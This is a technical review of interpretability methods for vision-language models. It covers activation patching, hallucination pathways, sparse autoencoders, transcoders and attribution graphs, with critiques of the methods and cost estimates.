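A researcher can replace "left" with "right" in a text prompt without changing anything else. Images have no equally simple substitution, and what the researcher can learn depends on how they corrupt the image.

Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with three times the tokens' standard deviation to all visual tokens. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing. Noise works with any picture and needs no image editing, but it destroys colour, shape and position all at once. If restoring a component brings back the answer, the component may have carried the object's colour, its outline or something about the whole scene. Noise is also as far from the model's usual input as Ge and colleagues' grey images are, so some components may matter only because they help the model recover from abnormal input.

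Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, changed one detail of an image at a time. For a question such as "Is the object red?", GPT-4o proposed a substitute like "green", a segmentation tool outlined the object, and an image editor repainted only that region. The researchers discarded the roughly 10% of edits that failed or altered something else. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly before the edit and its answer changed afterwards. This makes the effects easy to measure but leaves out every image where the edit did not change the answer.

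These edits let Wang and colleagues compare objects, attributes and relations separately in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, which noise over the whole image could not have done. Image tokens mattered most in roughly the first five layers, and question tokens mattered most after about layer 15. Between those layers, information about objects passed to the text earlier than information about attributes or relations.

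Masking single heads also showed which ones helped or hurt. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised the average to 89.5%, but this test used the same questions used to choose the heads. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects are present in an image, the gain was only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

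For questions about left and right, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used an even simpler edit. They mirrored photographs, which reverses the correct answer but keeps every object, colour and texture. Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 90.5% to 100% of the images in these sets, so it evidently handles mirrored photos well. Mirroring can't be used for questions about colour or object names, and because it moves the whole scene, it doesn't show which object's position the model relied on. Stöhr and colleagues instead used pairs of pictures in which only the two objects in the question had changed places.

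### Two routes from the picture to the answer

Salazar and colleagues tested whether the last token gets visual evidence directly from the visual tokens or through the question tokens. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B two pictures with the same question but different correct answers. While the model processed the first picture, they replaced the question tokens' hidden states at every layer with those from the second, so that the visual tokens supported one answer and the question tokens the other. The table gives the share of answers that matched the second picture.

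| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say how one object lies relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where one object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The model took an object's identity from the visual tokens and a relation between objects from the question tokens. Patching one layer at a time showed that the relation was first in the visual tokens, moved to the question tokens in the middle layers and then reached the last token. For the position of a single object, which tokens the model used depended on the kind of picture. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a crowded photograph may force the model to find the named object before it can determine the object's position.

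When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens began to affect object naming as well, although accuracy hardly changed. Rewording the question without listing answers did not change the route that visual evidence took to the answer.

In contrast, when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the image at every layer, object-naming accuracy stayed at 100% on drawn shapes and rose by 1.4 points on photographs. The direct route therefore does not seem essential for naming objects, and this experiment alone would suggest that the model does not use it.

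The likely explanation is that the question tokens serve as a backup. In a further test, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and inserted the question tokens' states from a run with the real picture. The model still named the object correctly for 81.9% of photographs and all drawn shapes. The question tokens therefore held the object's identity, even though the model followed the visual tokens when the two disagreed. So a model that still answers correctly when a route is blocked may normally use that route.

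Paired patching also creates an artificial situation, since no ordinary picture produces visual tokens that represent a circle and question tokens that represent a square. The experiment shows which source determines the answer when the two conflict, but both may contribute when they agree, as they normally do. Salazar and colleagues also left special tokens, such as those that mark the end of the user's turn, unchanged in all their interventions. Some evidence could pass through these tokens, in which case the results would lead readers to attribute it to the wrong route.

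The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. With the noise image, inserting question states for the position of a drawn shape gave a score of only 0.08 out of 1 on Salazar and colleagues' probability-based measure of restoration, because the model's most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. But among the four permitted answers, the model ranked the correct one first every time, so the information was clearly present even though the score did not reflect it.

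The split between object names and relations held for Qwen3-VL at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the main patterns also appeared in InternVL3.5-4B. LLaVA-1.5-7B used the text route for single positions even with drawn shapes. Its backup was also less effective. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the question tokens from attending to the image, LLaVA's accuracy at naming drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, its score without an image. The same intervention did not reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy.

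### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

In a picture of a blue banana, the visual evidence conflicts with the knowledge that bananas are yellow. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten VLMs 493 recoloured objects and asked what colour each object was. The logit for the visible colour was higher than the logit for the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When the usual colour had the higher logit, probes could still identify the visible colour about as confidently as in the successful cases. The researchers conclude that in these cases the model encodes the visible colour but fails to use it in its answer.

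They then tried activation patching on nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. While the model processed the blue banana, they inserted states from a run on a normal yellow one. They did this at a layer chosen with the logit lens, which had shown where the visible colour overtakes the usual one. The results depended on which tokens they replaced:

- All tokens: 60% to 84% of answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one.
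- Image tokens only: 51% to 84% changed.
- Text tokens only: 0% to 2% changed.
- The last token only: 0% to 1% changed.

The first result is almost guaranteed, because replacing every state at a layer amounts to replacing the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues never saw an answer change in the opposite direction, which is unsurprising for the same reason, although they treat it as evidence of a one-way causal effect.

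Separate results for image and text tokens show that, at the chosen layer, the colour that would decide the answer was still mostly in the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing only the image tokens produced 70% as many changes as replacing all tokens, so some of the information may already have moved to the text. In the three largest models, image tokens accounted for the full effect. This fits the direct route that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects. Their noise experiment is also a reason not to conclude, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues do, that text tokens provide no causal information. Text tokens may hold the colour but have less effect on the answer than image tokens that show a different one.

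These results do not explain why a model outputs "yellow" when the image shows blue. The inserted states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" was the correct answer for that picture, and the answers that changed were ones the model had originally got right. The argument that arbitration fails depends on the probes, which cannot show how the model used the colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that the final gap between the two logits predicts a model's success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847. They define success as a gap in favour of the visible colour, so a strong correlation is expected.

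In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used the same pictures to study the opposite error. They showed a model a blue strawberry and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The correct answer to the second question is red, but the five models tested gave the usual colour in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases, and mostly gave the colour in the picture instead.

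To find the components that decide between the two colours, Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed and patched states between the two questions. They used only examples where the model had answered both correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467. The decision formed in the second half of the network, and only 2.5% to 4.8% of attention heads had a clear influence. Most of these were "promoting" heads, which pushed the answer towards that of the run their states came from. Setting all promoting heads to zero at the last token changed 68% to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question to the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to the "here" question. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a VLM answers from the image by default and needs a small set of heads to override this with stored knowledge.

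The two runs differed only in the wording of the question, so some of these heads may matter because they pass on the instruction to ignore the picture, without carrying any knowledge about strawberries. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts.

A robustness check by Lietzow and colleagues shows that the results depend heavily on the pair of inputs. They kept the question fixed, changed the picture and looked for influential heads again. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the new set changed 40.6% of answers about the visible colour and only 1.4% of answers about the usual one. The asymmetry found in the main experiment also reversed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but not in the two PaliGemma models. Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that visual answers still survived better than knowledge-based answers had in the main experiment.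 But while changing the question had identified heads that support knowledge-based answers, changing the picture identified heads that mainly support visual answers in three of five models, so visual answers also depend on particular components in at least some models.

A second dataset gives their account some support. It contains odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and its answers are not limited to colours. The search recovered most of the same promoting heads, and removing the heads it found changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers, compared with 4% to 14% of visual ones. There were only 17 to 33 usable examples per model, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

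Both studies found that VLMs usually register the unusual colour and that the visible colour usually determines the answer. Their other findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because one study examines questions that should be answered from the picture and the other examines questions that should not. Their results for the last token look harder to reconcile, though. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching the last token had almost no effect and concluded that this standard technique fails for VLMs, while Lietzow and colleagues based their whole analysis on it.

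The choice of layer probably explains the difference. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched one layer per model, where the colour information was still in the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues patched all layers and found strong effects once the last token had received the relevant information. At the final layer, patching the last token must transfer the answer completely, because the model computes its logits from that state alone.

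### Components behind hallucinated objects

When a model answers "yes" to a question about whether an absent object is present, it may have a faulty component, or its normal components may have produced a wrong result. Liu and colleagues investigated these possibilities in five VLMs: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and InternVL3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested each model on 1,000 POPE questions about objects that often appear in similar scenes. For each question, they added noise to the picture and restored one attention or MLP component at a time.

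They then compared the indirect effects in correct answers and hallucinations. Parts with a larger effect in correct answers formed the "grounding pathway", and parts with a larger effect in hallucinations formed the "hallucination pathway". Between 26 and 48 parts per model met their criteria, so these circuits are not small. LLaVA-1.6-7B has 32 layers with two parts each, so the 48 that met the criteria make up three quarters of its language model.

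The best evidence that the second group matters comes from suppressing it. Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its parts by 0.25 or 0.5 and tested the models on 400 new questions. Hallucinations fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen parts tended to increase hallucinations slightly. In LLaVA, suppressing all 30 parts of the hallucination pathway lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they suppressed only the ten strongest. This reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of at most eight answers.

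Another finding by Liu and colleagues needs more caution. The grounding parts mostly pushed the model towards the truth when it answered correctly, but towards the error when it hallucinated. They infer that in hallucinations these parts had come to represent the model's non-visual expectation. However, patching restores states from the clean run, which in a hallucination gives the wrong answer. Restoring a part that carries much of that run's information will tend to bring back that run's answer, so the method would produce some reversal whatever the parts represent.

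The general layout was similar across the models. Hallucination parts clustered in the early layers and at both ends of the network, and grounding parts in the middle and later layers. However, the statistical test for this similarity only failed to find a difference between models, which is weaker than showing that they are alike. The detailed arrangement differed from model to model. Correlations between layer profiles never exceeded 0.33 in absolute value, and the two InternVL3 models were no more alike than unrelated models were. A list of suspicious layers from one model therefore can't be used to identify those in another, even within the same family.

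The same suppression also reduced errors about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the models. Errors about attributes such as colour fell noticeably in only two models, by 17% and 23%. Components that contribute to one kind of hallucination may contribute little to another.

### When the output is a robot's action

A vision-language-action model adds an action module to a VLM to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It outputs a series of continuous values, so researchers can't compare the logits of two answers. Wulff and Cangelosi instead measured how far the predicted movement was from the one in a recorded demonstration. They sampled 10,000 moments from ten household-style tasks in a simulator and studied the action modules of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

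In experiments on GR00T and π0.5, researchers left the camera images unchanged and corrupted the instruction. They substituted a synonym or a more general word, reversed a direction, named an object that was not in the scene, or left the instruction empty. In GR00T, where the low-compute estimate proved reliable, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers, while naming an absent object had about the same effect as a synonym. The influence of language followed a regular pattern that matched the spacing of the layers that pass information from the VLM to the action module. In π0.5, language had the most influence in the earliest layers and a few later ones.

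If a robot moves in much the same way when its instruction names a missing object, it may be choosing its action mainly from the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi cite supporting evidence from earlier work by Grant and colleagues, in which a model given an empty instruction behaved nearly identically to a normal run once visual activations from that run were inserted. The benchmark tasks may exaggerate how much models rely on vision, because each scene allows few sensible actions and a model can often guess the task from the picture.

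The experiment shows where instructions influence the action, but it does not trace visual evidence, because the images never changed. It also does not distinguish a robot that follows the new instruction from one that is confused by it. If the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a robot that correctly reaches right and a robot that reaches for nothing in particular both depart from the demonstration. To separate the two, a tester would need a demonstration of the new task or would have to let the robot finish the movement.

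### From a patching result to an explanation

Stöhr and colleagues tested whether the heads with the highest patching scores amount to a mechanism. They asked Gemma 3 4B, Ministral3-3B and InternVL3.5-4B about directions such as left and right, and ranked the heads by how well each restored the correct answer. For any set of heads H, let F(H) be the average logit difference when only those heads work normally and all others in the language model output their averages. The share of the behaviour that survives is

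[F(H) − F(none)] / [F(all) − F(none)].

This formula allows two tests. If H contains everything except the top heads, a score near 0 means the top heads are necessary. If H contains only the top heads, a score near 1 means they are sufficient.

Removing the top 12 heads from InternVL, the top 7 from Ministral or the top head from Gemma typically eliminated at least 90% of the effect. But these heads were far from sufficient on their own, since the models recovered half of the effect only when at least 71% of all heads worked normally. A head can be necessary because it passes on a result that many other heads computed, so finding it does not explain how the model worked out the direction.

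Knowing which heads are necessary can still help improve accuracy. Stöhr and colleagues amplified the signal in these heads that distinguishes opposite directions, which raised average accuracy by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL. Amplifying the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. Steering can work better at a different layer from the one where a decision becomes visible. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered InternVL2 towards the visible colour and gained up to 3.8 points at layer 3, but at most 0.3 at the layer where that colour overtook the usual one.

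Redundancy can hide components. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lietzow and colleagues found that removing the promoting heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of these, removing any one head alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the knowledge-based answers. An experiment that removes heads one at a time would find the mechanism in PaliGemma but might overlook most of it in Qwen. Liu and colleagues saw similar overlap when they restored whole pathways, with the joint effect averaging only 32% of the sum of the individual effects. Stöhr and colleagues found no single head in the vision encoder that mattered, perhaps also because many heads there contribute to the same function.

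The way examples are selected limits what patching can reveal about errors. Salazar, Lietzow and Stöhr, with their respective colleagues, each kept only pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly, because otherwise there is no correct behaviour to transfer. Gemma 3 4B answered only 69.4% of the directional questions correctly, so its necessary heads were identified using only questions it could answer. To explain a particular wrong answer, an investigator needs a closely matched input on which the model succeeds, and may not find one.

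Compute also limits how much of the network can be searched. Liu and colleagues needed between 2 and 18 hours per model on powerful GPUs to patch two parts per layer for 1,000 questions. Stöhr and colleagues chose small models partly because patching many heads takes a lot of compute. Testing every pair of Gemma's 272 heads for redundancy would take 36,856 runs for each pair of images, and testing all larger groups quickly becomes impossible.

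## Can a decision be drawn as a graph of features?

Activation patching can show that a hidden state or an attention head affects the answer, but not what it contributes. To find out, researchers try to split the model's internal vectors into parts that a person can name, such as "red light" or "hand". They then draw a graph of how those parts influence each other and the answer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

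Each MLP in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and each neuron computes one number per token. These neurons are hard to use as the parts of a graph because neurons are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. If a neuron responds to red lamps, ripe tomatoes and the word "stop", its activity on the traffic-light photo doesn't show which of these the model detected.

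### Rewriting a hidden state as a few features

Although a model may represent a huge number of concepts, only a few of them are relevant to any one token. A sparse autoencoder uses this to separate them. It expands a hidden state h into a much longer list of activations z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z belongs to one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state. A state at the lamp's visual token might become 3.1 times a "red light" direction plus 1.4 times a "round object" direction, and so on for a few dozen features. Training minimises

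‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually also fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without using fewer features.

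As a side effect, the penalty makes activations too small even when a feature is clearly present. Many researchers therefore drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token, a method known as top-k.

The autoencoder learns features without concept labels, so a person or another model has to name each feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) note in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* that work of this kind on images began with CLIP and similar encoders, where researchers found features for recognisable visual concepts.

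### Features that change with the training seed

Training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different set of features from the same model and data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, a text model. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Top-k autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with the penalty. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activations, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

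In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small text model, and counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average was higher than in Llama, possibly because of the smaller dictionary (16,384 features), the different model or the different way of matching features.

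Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Of the explanations a language model wrote for unstable features, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually across seeds, but together they covered much the same region of hidden-state space. Each run seems to have divided that region along different axes, so a missing feature need not mean that the information is missing.

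This is more reassuring about the broad content of a feature graph than about its individual nodes. A feature that has little effect on average may still determine a particular answer, and a rare one may be what an investigator is looking for. Gerasimov and colleagues propose a partial fix. They pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the hidden states about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the image features of a VLM.

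### Imitating an MLP layer instead

A sparse autoencoder describes what a hidden state contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and tries to predict the layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

with the training objective

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Each transcoder feature therefore links a pattern in the MLP's input to a change in its output. An ordinary autoencoder on the MLP's output might contain a feature for "say a colour", whereas a transcoder feature would also specify which input pattern triggers it. The top-k version again drops the penalty, so training minimises only the prediction error.

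The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where y is the vector to reproduce, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of y over the data. A perfect prediction scores 0, and always predicting the average scores 1. Damianos and colleagues trained transcoders with 40,960 features for every layer of Gemma 3 4B. The average FVU was 0.078 with the penalty but 0.049 when they kept the 64 largest activations. Keeping 256 gave a slightly worse result, 0.054.

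### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can replace each layer's MLP with a transcoder and trace how features affect one another on a single input. Ameisen and colleagues developed this method for text models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for applying it to open models. Yang and colleagues extended the library to handle images in Gemma 3 4B.

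The model first processes the photo and the question normally. The researchers then freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in that run. With these fixed and the transcoders bridging the MLPs, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),  w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t,

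where a_s is the activation of the source, d_s is the direction it adds, e_t is the direction the target responds to, and J describes how the frozen network carries a change from one place to the other.

Suppose a "red light" feature at the lamp's visual token has an activation of 4, and each unit raises the input of a "say red" feature at the answer position by 0.5, so the edge between them has a weight of 2. If a feature for the word "colour" in the question contributes another 1.5 and everything else contributes −0.5, the input to "say red" is 3. The weights of the edges into a feature always add up to its input.

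The graph has a serious gap because freezing the attention weights removes them from the explanation. It can show that information about the lamp reached the answer position, but not why an attention head selected the lamp instead of a car's brake lights. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model recognised that option as correct. Many visual questions depend largely on finding the right region, so the gap may matter even more for VLMs.

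The graph also shows only active features. If the model failed to answer "Green" because one feature suppressed another, the suppressed feature would normally be missing.

### What the transcoders fail to reproduce

Transcoders don't reproduce the MLPs exactly. The difference,

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x),

enters the graph as an error node. Error nodes influence features and the answer, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation. They make the totals match the original model on the input being studied.

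Even with an average FVU of about 0.05, errors can build up over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues measured this in an 18-layer text model by replacing all its MLPs without adding error nodes. Their largest replacement, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. They left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, which made the test harder.

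Error nodes restore the match, but the original model may still have used a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the two versions. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for steps between nearby layers than for long chains of steps.

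A graph may contain especially few interpretable features when the input is unusual. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused. A transcoder trained on ordinary photos might have the same problem with strange or manipulated pictures, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to understand.

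### Pruning and grouping

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. They then add up each node's influence on the output over all paths, using the same kind of matrix sum as VTRACE. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. Yang and colleagues used the same two thresholds, which usually left fewer than 2,000 features.

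A simpler graph explains less. The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features still in the graph. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' text examples, light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

People then group features with similar roles and name the groups. Yang and colleagues combined features that represented similar concepts or had similar effects, and added up the edges between groups. These choices affect the explanation considerably, and mistakes are easy to make. Ameisen and colleagues mistook features that detect the addition of a 6 and a 9 for features that represent sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could check every two-digit addition, whereas no one can list every possible picture of a hand.

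Naming visual features is even harder. Yang and colleagues looked at the images that activated each feature most and at attention-rollout maps from the vision encoder, but they acknowledge that the maps sometimes missed the relevant regions. For a sea otter picture, they added 30 more sea otter images, which made the features easier to interpret. But a small set of related images can make a label too narrow. If most of the examples were sea otters, a feature for wet fur would look like a sea otter feature.

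### What the graphs of Gemma 3 4B showed

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, with at most 48 active at once. They trained the transcoders on 144,000 stretches of text, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 images with questions and answers.

Transcoders trained on this mixture had a lower FVU at every layer than transcoders trained only on text. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that visual information makes the model's states easier to explain. However, they measured each version on its own kind of data, so the FVU may be lower because image tokens are easier to predict. Many of the 256 tokens from one photo carry nearly the same information.

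The main finding about the whole network is that features combining visual appearance and meaning emerge only from around layer 20. In earlier layers, most features responded either to images or to text. An image of Mars, for example, activated visual features for planets in general, then more specific ones, and finally a feature that responded both to the planet's appearance and to the word "Mars".

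The boundary at layer 20 is not sharp. In an addition problem shown as a picture, Yang and colleagues found lower-layer features that seemed to connect the image to the meaning of numerals. Krojer and colleagues' LatentLens also matched visual tokens to suitable words, starting in the earliest layers. That result is compatible with a boundary near layer 20, because a visual token can resemble a word's hidden state without activating the same transcoder feature as the word. But Yang and colleagues inspected selected examples by hand and do not report how many joint features each layer has, so the boundary is a rough estimate for one model.

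### Six fingers

In another example, Yang and colleagues showed the model a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered "5", and its logit for "6" was no higher than its logits for unrelated digits such as "1" or "7".

The graph contained a direct path from the image to features associated with five, and from there to the answer. A visual feature representing both a hand and the number five seemed to drive it. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six or for six objects, although they had seen features for groups of three in other pictures. This suggests that the model recognised a hand and gave the usual number of fingers instead of counting.

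The reason the sixth finger had no effect is less clear. In their main discussion, Yang and colleagues attribute the error to the vision encoder, which appears to emphasise "hand", and to later features that overpower the model's ability to count. They also say that features for the digit 6 were suppressed. In their appendix, however, they report finding no such feature in the graph, and suggest that the encoder may have represented the sixth finger too weakly or that the model may have ignored it.

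The graph does not show why a feature for six is absent. The encoder may have missed the sixth finger, another feature may have suppressed the feature for six, the transcoder may never have learned it, or the information may be in an error node. A probe for the number of fingers, trained on the encoder's output, would help distinguish the first possibility from the others.

### Swapping Mars for Earth

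Yang and colleagues also changed features to test whether they affect the output. To set a feature from its activation z to a new value v, they add the difference along the feature's direction d:

h ← h + (v − z)d.

In one experiment, researchers gave a vision-language model an image of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features they had found in the graph for an image of Earth. Later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

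This is causal evidence that these features can control the answer, which the graph alone could not provide. The intervention resembles activation patching but transfers a few named features instead of an entire hidden state. However, Yang and colleagues intervened on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection. They report no success rate over many pairs of images and no comparison with random features of equal strength. Adding enough of an "Earth" direction might produce "Earth" even if the model normally relies on other features as well.

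The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association between planets and spacecraft. The features may instead respond to pictures of space in general, which would make the label "space shuttle" too narrow.

Many nodes in their graphs were nearly identical visual features active at once. This may be partly because each layer has its own transcoder, so a concept that persists through ten layers can appear as ten features. These duplicates make the graph harder to read and, like redundant attention heads, can hide each other's importance.

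### The cost of 1,000 decisions

Yang and colleagues trained the transcoders for about 60 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. Building one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100. Finding the inputs that activate the roughly 1,000 features in a graph then took 20 GPU-hours. The table shows the compute needed to trace 1,000 decisions if each graph had about 1,000 features and investigators reused none of the feature analysis.

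| Step | GPU-hours each time | GPU-hours for 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Train the transcoders | 480 | 480 (once) |
| Compute the graph | 0.33 | 333 |
| Analyse the features | 20 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 20,813 |

Eight H100s would need about 108 days. This excludes the time people spend naming and grouping features, which would probably become the main obstacle at this scale.

Reusing the analyses of features would help because many features recur across pictures. At the same rate, analysing all 5.6 million features in advance would take about 111,000 GPU-hours, and would save computation only if more than 5,000 decisions were traced. That estimate is probably too high, since many features are almost never active and one pass through the images can cover many features.

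Investigators may also be able to skip the training, because Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provides ready-made sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But this would save only about 2% of the total in the table.

### Do transcoders give better explanations than sparse autoencoders?

Damianos and colleagues compared the two on Gemma 3 4B's captions, with both methods applied to the MLP outputs. They were almost equally accurate, with an FVU of 0.049 for the transcoders and 0.048 for the autoencoders. To score an image patch for a word such as "dog", the researchers added up

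f_i · (d_i · ∇y)

over all features and layers at that patch. Here f_i is a feature's activation, d_i is its direction and ∇y is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP's output. They then blanked out the ten highest-scoring patches and measured the change in the word's probability.

In the examples Damianos and colleagues show, the transcoder's patches fitted the word better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. They describe these effects as stronger and more stable but give no average over a test set, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

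Summing f_i d_i over all the features of a layer gives the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant. Both methods reconstruct that output about equally well, so a plain sum should give similar patch scores. Any difference would come mainly from the small parts that they reconstruct differently, rather than from how they divide the output into features. The advantage of transcoders is that they connect features across layers, which a ranking of patches doesn't test.

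As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photos with questions that didn't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?" Removing the ten highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer. This mostly confirms that the model didn't need the photo, since removing any ten patches would probably have had just as little effect. The graphs are more informative. They showed hardly any connection between the photo and the answer, which is evidence that the method doesn't always draw a convincing path from the photo.

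Damianos and colleagues also checked whether the features were monosemantic, meaning that each stood for a single thing. Across 10,000 samples from a caption dataset, only 4 of 40,960 features were active for just one distinct text token, and about half were active for between 21 and 100. They conclude that the features are not monosemantic. The test is very strict, since a good feature for animals should be active for "dog", "cat" and "horse". However, 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens, and these can hardly have a useful label.

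### Predicting hallucinations from the shape of a graph

A graph might help detect errors even if nobody can name its features. Damianos and colleagues tested this on 150 answers by Gemma 3 4B to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucination. GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each graph, they calculated five numbers: the average length of its paths, the number of layers the paths crossed, the distance between the tokens they connected, how evenly activation was spread over the features, and the share of the strongest feature.

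The differences were small. Paths spanned an average of 64.5 token positions in hallucinated answers and 69.6 in correct ones, and the strongest feature's share was 5.3% compared with 5.0%. A logistic regression on all five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one 68% of the time.

This is a modest signal from a small sample. A random classifier scored 0.55 in the same comparison rather than the expected 0.50, and with only 150 answers, the margin of error on 0.68 is roughly 0.09 either way. The most influential of the five numbers, the distance between tokens, may partly reflect the length of the question or answer. Damianos and colleagues didn't compare the classifier with simpler warning signs, such as answer length or the model's own probabilities, and they don't claim it beats detectors based on the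 output. Because each graph takes 20 minutes, the classifier would need to be clearly better than these alternatives to be worth using.

### What cross-layer transcoders and automatic labels could repair

A cross-layer transcoder reduces duplicates by letting a feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If aᵐ holds the activations of the features at layer m, the predicted output at layer l is

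ŷˡ = Σ_{m≤l} W_dec^{m→l} aᵐ.

With a cross-layer transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers can be a single node. In Ameisen and colleagues' text model, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features for a prompt about capital cities. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer, and the average path for the prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

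The shorter graph can omit real steps. With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other over several layers, but this interaction disappeared in the cross-layer version. If the interaction also occurs in the original model, the shorter graph is less faithful.

Size is another problem, because every layer needs a separate set of output directions for each later layer. With features numbering e times the model's width d and with L layers, Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

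(e d² / 2)(L² + 3L).

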